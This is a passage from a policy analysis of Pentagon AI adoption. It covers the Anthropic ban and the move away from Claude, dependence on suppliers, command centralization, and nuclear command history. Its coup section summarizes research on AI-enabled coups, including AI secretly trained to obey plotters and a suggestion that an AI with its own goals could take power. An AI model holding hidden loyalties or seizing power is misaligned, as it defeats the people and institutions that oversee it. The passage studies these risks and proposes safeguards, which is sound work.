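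Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later, seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They argued that the official justification was a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before starting any formal process, according to Vincent (2026), *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

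The former officials also pointed out that the ruling applies nationwide unless a higher court changes it, because no other court can revisit it. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

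If the ruling in the litigation stands, a company that sells AI to the military risks losing its other business with defense contractors whenever a negotiation fails. Some companies may then accept terms they would otherwise have refused. Others may stay away, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer alternative suppliers.

### The migration by date

The military used Claude in its attack on Iran within hours of the ban, Semafor reported on March 4. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, a deadline of September 2.

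On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic tools then in use in the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Officials later gave figures for 38 days of strikes, which ended in early April, so Claude was probably available throughout them. The Marine Corps moved sooner, with one of its colonels saying on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in MSS (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

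In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Anthropic's Claude across classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's comments about Anthropic later raised doubts about whether the ban on the company would last, but a top Pentagon official reaffirmed it on September 3. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as "not entirely aligned".

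Michael gave the fullest account on September 10. He said about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", which, combined with Stanley's estimate, places the Maven switch between late April and July. By Michael's figures, about a tenth of the classified work was still on Claude eight days after the 180-day deadline, unless somebody had extended it.

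However, the BBC reported in October that sources had seen Claude still in use in late September. Both accounts can be true if the sources saw it in the unfinished 10%. If they saw it in Maven, Michael's statement was wrong, or true only of the default model. The Pentagon does not appear to have published which systems it moved or when, so the conflict remains unresolved.

Michael said the change had "been great", and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own decision and cited no test. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, but mostly blamed missing connections. The Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email.

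The episode was a fairly gentle test of supplier dependence. The customer chose the date, the supplier was supposed to help with the handover, and the old model kept running in the meantime. A supplier that went bankrupt or discovered a serious security flaw might give no notice. But the military might also move faster in a real emergency, since it could accept a poorly tested replacement, which it had no reason to do in 2026.

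### What several models fix

Michael proposes having multiple models available, which lets staff switch to another if a supplier leaves, raises its price or falls behind. This helps less with wrong answers, because different models make many of the same errors.

The platform probably made the change easier because MSS reaches language models through a single Palantir layer, where engineers could connect a new model without rebuilding every tool that used the old one. That may be why Maven switched models before the last tenth of the classified work did. But it also means MSS needs Palantir's software to reach any model.

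Suppose the platform and each model work 99% of the time and fail independently. With one model, the system works 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% of the time, so users lose about 7.3 days a year. A second model cuts the loss to about 3.7 days. Adding more models barely reduces it further, because the platform alone is down for 3.65 days a year. Once it has two models, the Pentagon would do more good by spending its next dollar on the platform.

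Replacing Palantir would also be much harder than replacing Anthropic. A language model takes in text and returns text, so a competitor's model fits into roughly the same place. Palantir's platform holds the definitions that link a detection to a target record, the sequence of approvals, each user's permissions, and the small tools that staff have built. More than 100,000 people have learned to use it. Even if the government owns all the data, another company would have to rebuild most of the rest.

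The military's contracts are making it more dependent on its suppliers. In 2025 the Army combined 75 separate contracts into one agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Buying in bulk should lower the price, but it also makes leaving Palantir a bigger decision. By contrast, Hegseth's requirement that programs document their interfaces should let a competitor replace a tool at the edge of MSS, though it would help less with replacing the core.

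The Army faces the same choice with NGC2, where Anduril supplies the common data layer. This layer collects information from sensors and units, puts it in a shared format and passes it to the applications. More than 60 vendors contribute, so the Army can lose the maker of a map or a fuel-planning tool and install another. If it lost Anduril, all 40 or more applications would need a new source of data at once. A fault in the layer would also reach all of them, although the prototype's security problems show that faults in one vendor's application can endanger the whole system too.

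A single layer is still defensible. If each division had its own, 60 vendors would have to adapt their software to every version, and two divisions fighting side by side might be unable to share targets. A second complete platform would be expensive and, if staff rarely used it, unreliable. A cheaper precaution would be to regularly copy the most important records into a format that any company's software can read, and to keep a plain map that can display them. In an outage, staff would lose the language models and the ranking of weapons, but they would still know where their own troops were.

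### Allies on an American platform

NATO bought its own version of MSS in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs the alliance's operations. It completed the purchase within six months of setting out what it needed. France began building a national data platform, Artemis, in 2017 but did not award the full production contract until 2022. An ally that wants to avoid American software may have to wait years for an alternative.

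The United States can order Palantir to change something, or at least threaten it as it threatened Anthropic, but allies such as Denmark and Spain cannot. They could lose a model or a feature because of a dispute in Washington in which they had no say.

The Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine at short notice in March 2025. The suspension lasted about a week, and the satellite company Maxar also cut off Ukrainian accounts that used imagery bought by the US government. Ukraine still had its own drones and some European intelligence, but Europe had no full substitute for American satellites. The suspension was a political decision, so a better contract or a more reliable network would not have prevented it.

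Swiss army staff warned in an internal report on Palantir, which became public in December 2025, that the US government might gain access to Swiss data and that the army would depend on the company's specialists. They recommended looking for alternatives. Switzerland is neutral and has little need to share targets with American forces. For Poland or Estonia, which expect to fight beside those forces, refusing the common platform could be more dangerous than adopting it.

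### Four outages

Suppliers can also fail without any dispute.

| Outage | What users lost | How long it lasted | What worked instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, February 2022 | Satellite internet on tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Weeks for customers who needed a new modem | Landlines, and later Starlink |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty update, and days to repair most machines | Repair by hand, and paper records |
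| Starlink, July 2025 | Satellite internet worldwide, including along Ukraine's front | About two and a half hours | Drone missions without shared video |
| Amazon data centers in the Gulf, March 2026 | Cloud services in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Amazon warned of a prolonged recovery | Copies in other regions, for customers who had them |

Viasat's investigation found that an intruder had entered the network used to manage the modems and sent many of them commands that overwrote their memory. Others had suspected a corrupted update. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first called the attack a huge loss for communications, but later explained that the military had mainly relied on landlines, with the satellite link as a backup. The landlines limited the damage because Ukraine had never removed them.

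Starlink, the satellite service of Musk's company SpaceX, then became the main connection for much of Ukraine's army. When a software failure stopped the network in July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, said it was down along the entire front. Crews flew missions without sending video back to headquarters. The outage was tolerable because it lasted two and a half hours at night, but a longer one during a Russian assault could have been much worse.

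The supplier's own choices can have the same effect. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a 2022 counteroffensive, and that troops lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine has kept using Starlink, presumably because nothing else offers as much capacity in a terminal a soldier can carry.

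The CrowdStrike failure began with a security company's routine update that crashed Windows computers as they started, so technicians could not send the correction over the network and often had to visit each machine to delete a file. A military that installs the same monitoring software on every computer accepts a similar risk, even if the software is good at stopping intruders. It can reduce the risk by updating a few machines first, but the delay leaves the others exposed to any flaw the update was meant to fix.

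Commercial clouds are designed on the assumption that separate sites will rarely fail together, which did not hold during the Iranian strikes. Amazon divides each region into zones, which are groups of data centers, and places the zones far enough apart that one fire or power failure should not affect two of them. Drones hit two facilities in the Emirates directly, disabling two of the region's three zones, and a strike nearby damaged a site in Bahrain. If each zone had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any day, and the zones failed independently, two particular zones would fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. In a war the failures are not independent, because an enemy can attack both zones in one morning.

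### The AI Arsenal

AI Arsenal is the name of the Pentagon's plan to spread its own computing across national, regional and portable centers.

The plan would handle some of these outages better than others. A truck with its own computer and a recent copy of the data could have kept working during the Starlink failure, at least for the staff beside it. The regional centers would be fixed buildings, and any near the fighting would be within range of the kind of drones that hit Amazon. Three tiers would offer little protection against a CrowdStrike-style error if all of them received the same update on the same day.

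The tiers also can't fully substitute for each other. It would take at least 100 portable units to match the power supply of a single national center, so a headquarters that lost its connection would probably have to use a smaller model, with fewer users and older data. Some tasks would still work well, such as marking vehicles in a drone's video with a small computer-vision model, but a search for patterns across a whole theater would have to wait until the connection returned.

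## Does a shared system pull authority toward the top?

A shared system makes it easier for senior commanders to take over decisions, but they don't have to. The Maven Smart System (MSS) can show a general and a captain the same map. Whether the general then directs the captain depends on orders, habits and the approval steps in the software. US doctrine favors leaving the captain free to act, although the Air Force has mostly done the opposite for decades. A more distant political worry is that AI might one day replace so many soldiers that a leader could seize power illegally without their cooperation.

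### Mission command

In mission command, a superior states what a unit should achieve and why, and the subordinate chooses how. Suppose a company has orders to keep enemy trucks from crossing a river until dawn so that the rest of the brigade can withdraw. If the enemy starts building a second bridge two miles upstream, the captain can move the company there without asking. A captain ordered only to guard the existing bridge might wait for new instructions while the trucks crossed at the new one.

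The idea comes from Prussia, which reformed its army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan could be relied on beyond the first major encounter with the enemy. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He warned that a commander who kept intervening would take over other people's work and end up with more than one person could do. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) similarly says that commanders should delegate because no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle or can keep up with the number of them.

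Army doctrine recommends tighter control when several units have to act in close sequence, as in an air assault or a river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit. It also recommends that commanders consider how well trained a unit is and how clear the legal questions are when deciding how much control to keep. Commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for the result, so even a commander who believes in mission command has a reason to keep watching subordinates.

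### The Air Force's formula

For more than 45 years the Air Force's main principle was "centralized control, decentralized execution", according to the Mitchell Institute (2023), an airpower think tank. In 2021 the Air Force changed it to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". The examples in the table are invented.

| Part of the formula | Who holds the authority | Example |
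|---|---|---|
| Centralized command | The air commander for a whole theater | Assigns most of the week's bombers to the defense of one island |
| Distributed control | Subordinate commanders, such as the head of a wing | Plans, launches and assesses the wing's own strikes around the island |
| Decentralized execution | People carrying out a mission, such as the leader of a large formation | Changes the route when an enemy radar switches on |

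Distributed control, the new middle term, matters most here because it lets a wing commander run the whole cycle, from planning strikes to judging their results, while a formation leader adapts one mission on the air commander's behalf. A wing commander with this authority could continue for some time after losing contact with the theater headquarters.

The Air Force has been slow to apply its own formula. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) acknowledges that recent decades "typified centralization at all levels". *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) still calls centralized control through the theater's air operations center "the preferred C2 method", though it aims to make distributed control normal eventually. Under this doctrine, poor communications are a reason to delegate authority, but authority should generally stay at the theater level when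 communications are good, so a better network weakens the case for delegating.

A commander may also decline to delegate because subordinates lack the staff or equipment to run operations themselves. That is sensible in the short term, but the subordinates may never develop the ability if nobody gives them the chance.

### Why a common picture invites intervention

Stanley told Congress, as an achievement, that MSS provides a "single-pane-of-glass" for decision-makers from the forward operator to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the President. His testimony is evidence of who can use the system, but no public evidence shows a president using it to direct a small unit. The shared view does remove a practical obstacle to such direction, because a general who once had to call a captain to learn what was happening can now look at the screen and call with instructions instead.

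Greg Galey, an Air Force major who manages air battles, calls this a "persistent temptation to translate awareness into intervention". *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026) argues that commanders confuse being able to observe a decision with having to make it.

Fear of blame also tempts commanders to keep decisions for themselves. Air Force doctrine warns that commanders held responsible for things beyond their control will protect themselves by withholding authority. A shared system probably makes this worse, because a general who could have watched a bad strike will find it harder to say afterwards that it was the captain's decision.

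The Air Force's example of the harm comes from Bosnia. On March 12, 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French troops serving with the United Nations near the town of Bihac. Two NATO attack planes arrived within minutes of the request for help, but the UN Secretary-General's special representative, who had to approve an attack, first spent hours seeking a political solution. Approval came at midnight. The mission was then cancelled because of bad weather, communications problems and difficulty finding the targets again. Many French soldiers had been injured in the meantime.

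Bihac is good evidence that withholding authority can get people killed. It is weaker evidence about the effect of shared screens, because the delay was political and a faster network would not have shortened it. The representative also had a reason to keep the decision, since an airstrike could have widened the war.

The number of targets limits how far a general can centralize approval. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, a general who spent five minutes on each would need more than 28 hours to review one day's targets. The general could delegate the approvals or approve long lists at once. Approving lists would preserve the general's formal authority, but the people and software that compiled them would choose most of the targets.

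### Would faster networks make mission command obsolete?

Joseph McGiffin (2024), an Army captain teaching at West Point, questioned in *Mission (Command) Complete* whether mission command would stay relevant. He treats it largely as a solution to slow communications. Headquarters used to be too far from the scouts and troops to decide in time, so commanders had to delegate. AI and a network joining all the services would reduce the delay without further delegation. Autonomous weapons might later replace some subordinate units, which would move decisions back up the chain of command.

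McGiffin expects only some authority to move upward. He thinks tactical units will need more freedom than mission command usually gives them, while the headquarters between them and the top become "extraneous and cumbersome", so the middle of the hierarchy would lose the most authority.

His argument is strongest where delay was the reason for delegating. An air-defense commander with a fast, reliable link may well choose better than a battery that sees only its own radar. But the Army also delegates because people on the spot know things that never enter a network. A lieutenant may see that the soldiers are exhausted, or that a crowd is gathering behind the target. AI can help a general process more reports, but it can't supply information that nobody recorded.

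McGiffin's example of the technology working is the early response to COVID-19, when the general in charge of US Northern Command said shared data and AI gave him "decision superiority". That response did not test whether the technology works when an enemy is jamming satellite links. China's military plans to attack an opponent's command system first, and a force that had abolished its middle headquarters would have fewer people able to take over if that attack succeeded.

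### Sharing information and keeping permission local

The opposing argument is that junior commanders can act alone more safely when they know what everyone else knows. With a shared map, a captain can see that a friendly patrol has entered a village and hold fire without calling anyone. Another captain might notice an enemy column heading for an unguarded bridge and move before headquarters has read the report. Army doctrine requires information to reach the lowest possible level for this reason, and the Air Force expects widely shared awareness to be a "lynchpin" of distributed control.

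Galey turns this into a design rule using Perrow's idea of coupling. Information should be tightly coupled, so it spreads quickly across the force, while authority should be as loosely coupled as the risk allows. His strongest example is the Battle of Britain in 1940. Radar stations and human observers sent reports to filter rooms, which gave the Royal Air Force a common picture of incoming raids. Local sector stations decided when to launch fighters and guided them toward the enemy, without waiting for London. In the 1944 invasion of Normandy, the Allies planned the air campaign centrally, but local air commanders redirected fighter-bombers as German forces moved.

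These cases show that a force can share information and still delegate, but not that it usually will. Galey chose successful cases, and commanders in 1940 were less tempted to intervene because they couldn't watch live video from a cockpit.

Bad communications may even have protected subordinates' initiative in one case from the Pacific. General George Kenney, who commanded the air forces there under Douglas MacArthur, faced long distances and unreliable links, and had nothing like a modern common picture. He created air task forces with their own planning staffs, gave them missions and areas, and left the detailed planning to their commanders.

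Later technology seems to have both encouraged and discouraged centralization. In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) examined US doctrine and operations from 1989 to 1993 and treated new technologies as both obstacles and aids to mission command. They suggest that the Army's 1993 revision of its main operations manual can be read as a correction in favor of mission command. If so, an institution can respond to a technology that encourages centralization, but it has to do so deliberately.

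For a platform like MSS, the approval workflow probably matters more than the map. Galey observes that early command systems had built-in assumptions about who decides, and that these shaped commanders' behavior as much as doctrine did. If the software sends every strike request to the theater headquarters by default, captains will wait for an answer whatever their doctrine recommends.

Galey would reserve decisions for the top only in a short list of cases, such as a high risk of escalation, extremely scarce weapons or irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted to keep another decision at the top would have to justify it. A military could write such a list into its software. It might, for instance, let a brigade approve strikes on mobile launchers in its own area, and give the brigade some further powers if it lost contact with headquarters for 15 minutes. Air Force doctrine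 already provides for "conditions-based authorities" of this kind.

Delegation would not correct bad data, however. A captain who received the old record for the Minab school could have attacked it sooner than a general would. A local commander with authority to strike a fixed building should therefore still need an independent check of what the building is before striking it.

### Keeping the habit of acting alone

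Even officers who have the authority to act may stop using it. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that a commander's intuition develops through practice and that working with AI erodes it, because people begin to defer to the machine. In their Modern War Institute article, Smith and Atwell warn that distant headquarters might micromanage units and that decisions might stall while approvals pass through several levels of command.

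The mechanism is plausible, since people generally get worse at things they don't practice. But the US military does not appear to have published results from an exercise that measures it. Public accounts of the 4th Infantry Division's training under simulated attack, for example, don't show how well its junior officers made decisions when they lost contact. The military could measure this by deliberately disconnecting units during exercises.

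The war in Ukraine offers some evidence. Ukrainian drone crews kept flying during the Starlink outage of July 2025, when headquarters could not watch them. Russian troops fared worse in 2022. After their official communications failed, many improvised with cell phones and insecure radios, which let Ukrainian forces locate them. A unit therefore needs practice with a safe backup as well as permission to improvise. Neither case isolates the effect of a shared map, because the two armies also differed in training and equipment.

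### Soldiers as a check on political power

A general who directs a captain is still using lawful authority, whereas *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about leaders who would use military AI to gain power they have no right to.

They start by observing that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials have to carry out decrees, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI could do this work, plotters would need far fewer people. The AI would also have to obey the plotters rather than the law, either because its makers openly designed it to serve one leader or because someone secretly trained that loyalty into it. Finally, a small group would need to control very capable systems that its opponents could not match.

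The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose a plot fails if anyone refuses, and each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing. With 1,000 people, the chance that everyone obeys is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With ten people, it is about 90%.

Real coups don't need everyone to obey, and soldiers don't decide independently whether to do so. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), drawing on earlier research about coups, notes that units respond to visible signs of who is in control and who seems likely to win support. Both refusal and obedience can therefore spread. Human soldiers are an imperfect check, since they carried out past coups.

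Automation could also weaken this check without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government can't antagonize its police and soldiers too much, or do too much harm to the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated surveillance and military units would make the government less dependent on police and soldiers. They could also make mass protest less effective, which would remove another reason for the government to respond to its citizens.

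### Decision support and autonomous forces

MSS supports decisions that people then carry out, which is very different from what Davidson and colleagues assume. An unlawful order to bomb a parliament would still need pilots to fly the aircraft and crews to load the bombs. Even a president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, depends on people to carry out the order.

However, decision support does leave fewer people who might question an order or report it. If about 20 people can do the targeting work of more than 2,000, as the Scarlet Dragon exercises suggested, the reduction mainly saves labor, but it also means far fewer people will know what a force is preparing to attack.

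Drone swarms come closer to fitting the assumption. Stanley told Congress about Swarm Forge, a Pentagon program to develop semi-autonomous swarms. One operator directing a hundred armed drones could replace many pilots who might have refused orders. The operator would still rely on people to fuel, arm and repair the drones, so the change in political risk depends on how much of that work machines also take over.

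### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and colleagues propose that military AI should follow the law rather than the wishes of one person. This would help most against a blatantly illegal order, and less when a leader claimed emergency powers under a disputed law or when two people both claimed to be the lawful commander. Whoever decides how the AI interprets the law would also gain power over the military. A cautious system might refuse a lawful order during an attack, a danger close to the one the D.C. Circuit accepted in the Anthropic case.

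They also want governments to use several independent suppliers and overseers, so that no single company or official controls every system. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing power helps only if no one group can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a military has models from three companies, but one office runs the network they all use. That office could shut out all three, so for this purpose they amount to one safeguard. The military could add a second by running one of the models on a separate network with a different administrator, but not by adding a fourth supplier to the same network.

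Spreading powerful AI more widely is also risky, because more people could misuse it and overseers would have more to monitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. It also reasonably points out that concentration doesn't by itself lead to disaster, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues give part of the explanation, which is that a court ruling has little effect if nobody with force will uphold it. But their argument still depends on the premise that AI could replace most of the people who might uphold the ruling.

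A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thought the danger was greater than the original argument implied. Plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and would have few people to help control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but probably not a reckless one.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* calls a gradual consolidation of power "probably more plausible" than a coup. Officials would still sign the orders, but computer systems would determine which options they could choose. This would not require autonomous forces. A general who approves long target lists or chooses among options from Agent Network is in a similar position. An office that could quietly change how the software ranks those options would gain influence without any change in formal authority. The Pentagon could guard against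 this now by recording every such change and giving an inspector outside the chain of command access to the record.

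## Why is nuclear command kept apart, and how separate is it now?

The United States keeps nuclear command apart from other military systems because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and nobody could call the missiles back. The separation is strongest for authority, since only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. It is much weaker for equipment, because some of the satellites that would warn of a nuclear attack or carry the president's order also serve conventional forces.

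Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the systems for detecting an attack, helping the president decide, and sending orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the aim of NC3 as the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. These aims conflict because a code lock that stops a thief will also stop a loyal crew whose code never arrives.

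The Soviet Union put more weight on "always" in the 1980s, when it built a system called Perimeter. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to missiles in their silos if nuclear bombs were exploding and nobody could reach the country's leaders. This made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, but it also left very few people to stop a mistake.

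### Barriers against unauthorized use and false warning

Under two-person control, nobody may handle a nuclear weapon or carry out a launch alone. Coded locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone without the right code from arming a weapon. Hays connects the spread of these locks with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers at times felt they were losing control of the forces. Orders also carry authentication codes, which a launch crew compares with codes it already holds, so a forged order should fail.

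The codes, locks and two-officer requirement would not stop a launch if the president gave a valid order because of a false alarm. To guard against false alarms, the United States relies on "dual phenomenology", confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars then track the missile. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. If an infrared satellite had been in orbit, it would have detected no launch.

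| Safeguard | What it prevents | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person control | One officer acting alone | Two officers working together, or obeying a mistaken order |
| Coded locks | Use of a stolen weapon | A stolen code |
| Authenticated orders | A forged order | A genuine order based on a false warning |
| Two kinds of sensor | A false alarm from one kind of sensor | An error that enters after the sensors have reported |

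The last gap in the table caused the two best-known American false alarms.

### November 1979: test data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The attack was a test simulation that had somehow entered the live warning system. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to other command posts, including those at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

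A memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), describes how officers identified the false alarm. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute because they also received some sensor data directly. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites showed nothing to support the warning either. The officers established that the attack was false in less than six minutes.

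Ten fighters took off anyway, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert, and that the system had corrected its errors before they could "cascade in a dangerous way". He was defending his own department, but his timings support his main point, because they show that the direct sensor data exposed the error almost immediately.

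Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was less reassured and wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own, and an official could not promise that they wouldn't.

According to the National Security Archive, the test data reached the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce afterwards, although early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The Pentagon first responded by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD then built a separate test center for $16 million. Physical separation was a better remedy than the rule alone because it would work even if nobody ever learned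 how the data had crossed over.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, but when its officers called NORAD, the staff there had seen no missiles.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, found that both commands had described their screens correctly. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the communications equipment was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The sensors and the computers that analyzed their data were working properly.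 NORAD had no display of what it was sending out, so its staff could not see the error.

Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the warning was false, because the direct sensor feeds showed no missiles, the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its procedures had already triggered the flight. On June 6, NORAD tried to reproduce the fault and succeeded, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

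Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). Both can be right, since starting a bomber's engines to protect it from attack can be premature and still be many steps short of launching a weapon. But the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same alarms could have been far more dangerous during a crisis, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. This seems right, because officers find it easier to disbelieve a warning when they aren't expecting an attack.

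Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite failure. They observed some confusion after officers recognized the false data, and asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy could create that situation on purpose.

### What NORAD separated and duplicated

GAO's review attributed the false alarms to procedural mistakes and a lack of software checks. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines and switched to an ordinary test message. It added software to compare each outgoing message with the original data, and a screen that showed its staff what the other command posts were receiving. Its commander now had to release every outgoing warning. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

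NORAD also built backup systems that could bypass its main computers. Previously, a failure in the communications segment could have brought down the whole warning system.

Some of NORAD's wider problems came from too much standardization. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made it use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process warnings in real time. NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements and spend almost $3 million a year adapting the software. GAO recommended letting NORAD choose its own computers, as long as they could still exchange data with the standard network. This is still a sensible way to combine integration and separation, because systems can share an interface without being identical.

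Hart and Goldwater suggested a similar division for the organization. Four Air Force commands shared the management of the warning system, and the senators wanted one commander in charge of its resources. But they recommended keeping the judgment of whether an attack was under way separate from the decision about how to respond. During the Cold War, NORAD did the first and SAC prepared to do the second. This separation is a plausible principle, but its support was mostly intuition. The senators admitted that it had received little or no formal study, although nobody they consulted disagreed with it.

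Having several command posts did not always help. Bowsher reported in 1985 that they still processed the same data differently, so they could reach different conclusions about an attack. Disagreement between screens had helped expose the 1980 false alarm, but in a real attack it could waste minutes. False alarms had also continued.

### October 2010: fifty missiles out of contact

On October 23, 2010, five underground launch centers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with all 50 of their Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of US land-based nuclear missiles. The incident did not involve a false warning.

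Each center regularly queries the missiles electronically to check their condition. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the queries had fallen out of sequence and jammed the network, like 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie channel. According to *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013), investigators traced the problem to a replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch short of fully inserted. The same thing had happened in 1998, and the Air Force had never adopted some of the resulting recommendations. One recommended precaution was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing one.

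After about 45 minutes the crews had isolated the fault and moved control of all 50 missiles to a single center. The Air Force said that the fault had never affected its ability to use the missiles in a war. An airborne launch center could have taken over, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, later argued that the underground crews could neither have fired the missiles nor known whether someone else was trying to.

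These accounts are compatible because the aircraft protected the "always" half of the rule, while the crews temporarily lost some of their ability to protect the "never" half. Press reports discussed in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) said that intrusion alarms had also gone offline. Security forces spent several hours checking all 50 sites in person.

All five launch centers used the network that failed. The aircraft was a better backup than additional launch centers on that network because it did not rely on it.

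### NC3 today

The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2025 that, by some estimates, American NC3 consists of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Pentagon to spend $154 billion maintaining and modernizing them from 2025 through 2034. In 2013 it estimated the ten-year cost of nuclear command and communications at $56 billion, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same things.

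| Job | Current system | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Detect missile launches from space | SBIRS infrared satellites | Next-Gen OPIR satellites, then larger numbers in lower orbits |
| Carry protected messages by satellite | AEHF satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM |
| Give the president a command post in the air | E-4B aircraft | E-4C |
| Relay orders to submarines | E-6B aircraft | E-130J |
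| Launch land-based missiles from the air | E-6B aircraft | Undecided as of 2025 |

The E-6B, in the last row, is the kind of backup the Air Force relied on in 2010. Its replacement will do only one of its two jobs, relaying orders to submarines. In 2025 Strategic Command, which took over responsibility for nuclear forces from SAC in 1992, was still studying what to do about the other job.

Modernization also means replacing old analog equipment with digital systems, which Hays expects to be faster and more resilient but more vulnerable to cyberattack. Strategic Command's chief has led the whole NC3 effort since 2018, although Hays thinks too many responsibilities are still divided among other organizations.

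NC3 is already connected to conventional forces. The AEHF satellites carry messages for both. Infrared satellites and warning radars also help missile defenses find incoming missiles, and the satellites detect conventional missiles in regional wars. Defense officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional networks further, and want to use commercial systems too. Hays writes that NC3 modernization has to align with CJADC2, the effort to connect the services and allies. No public evidence shows that MSS handles nuclear warnings or orders.

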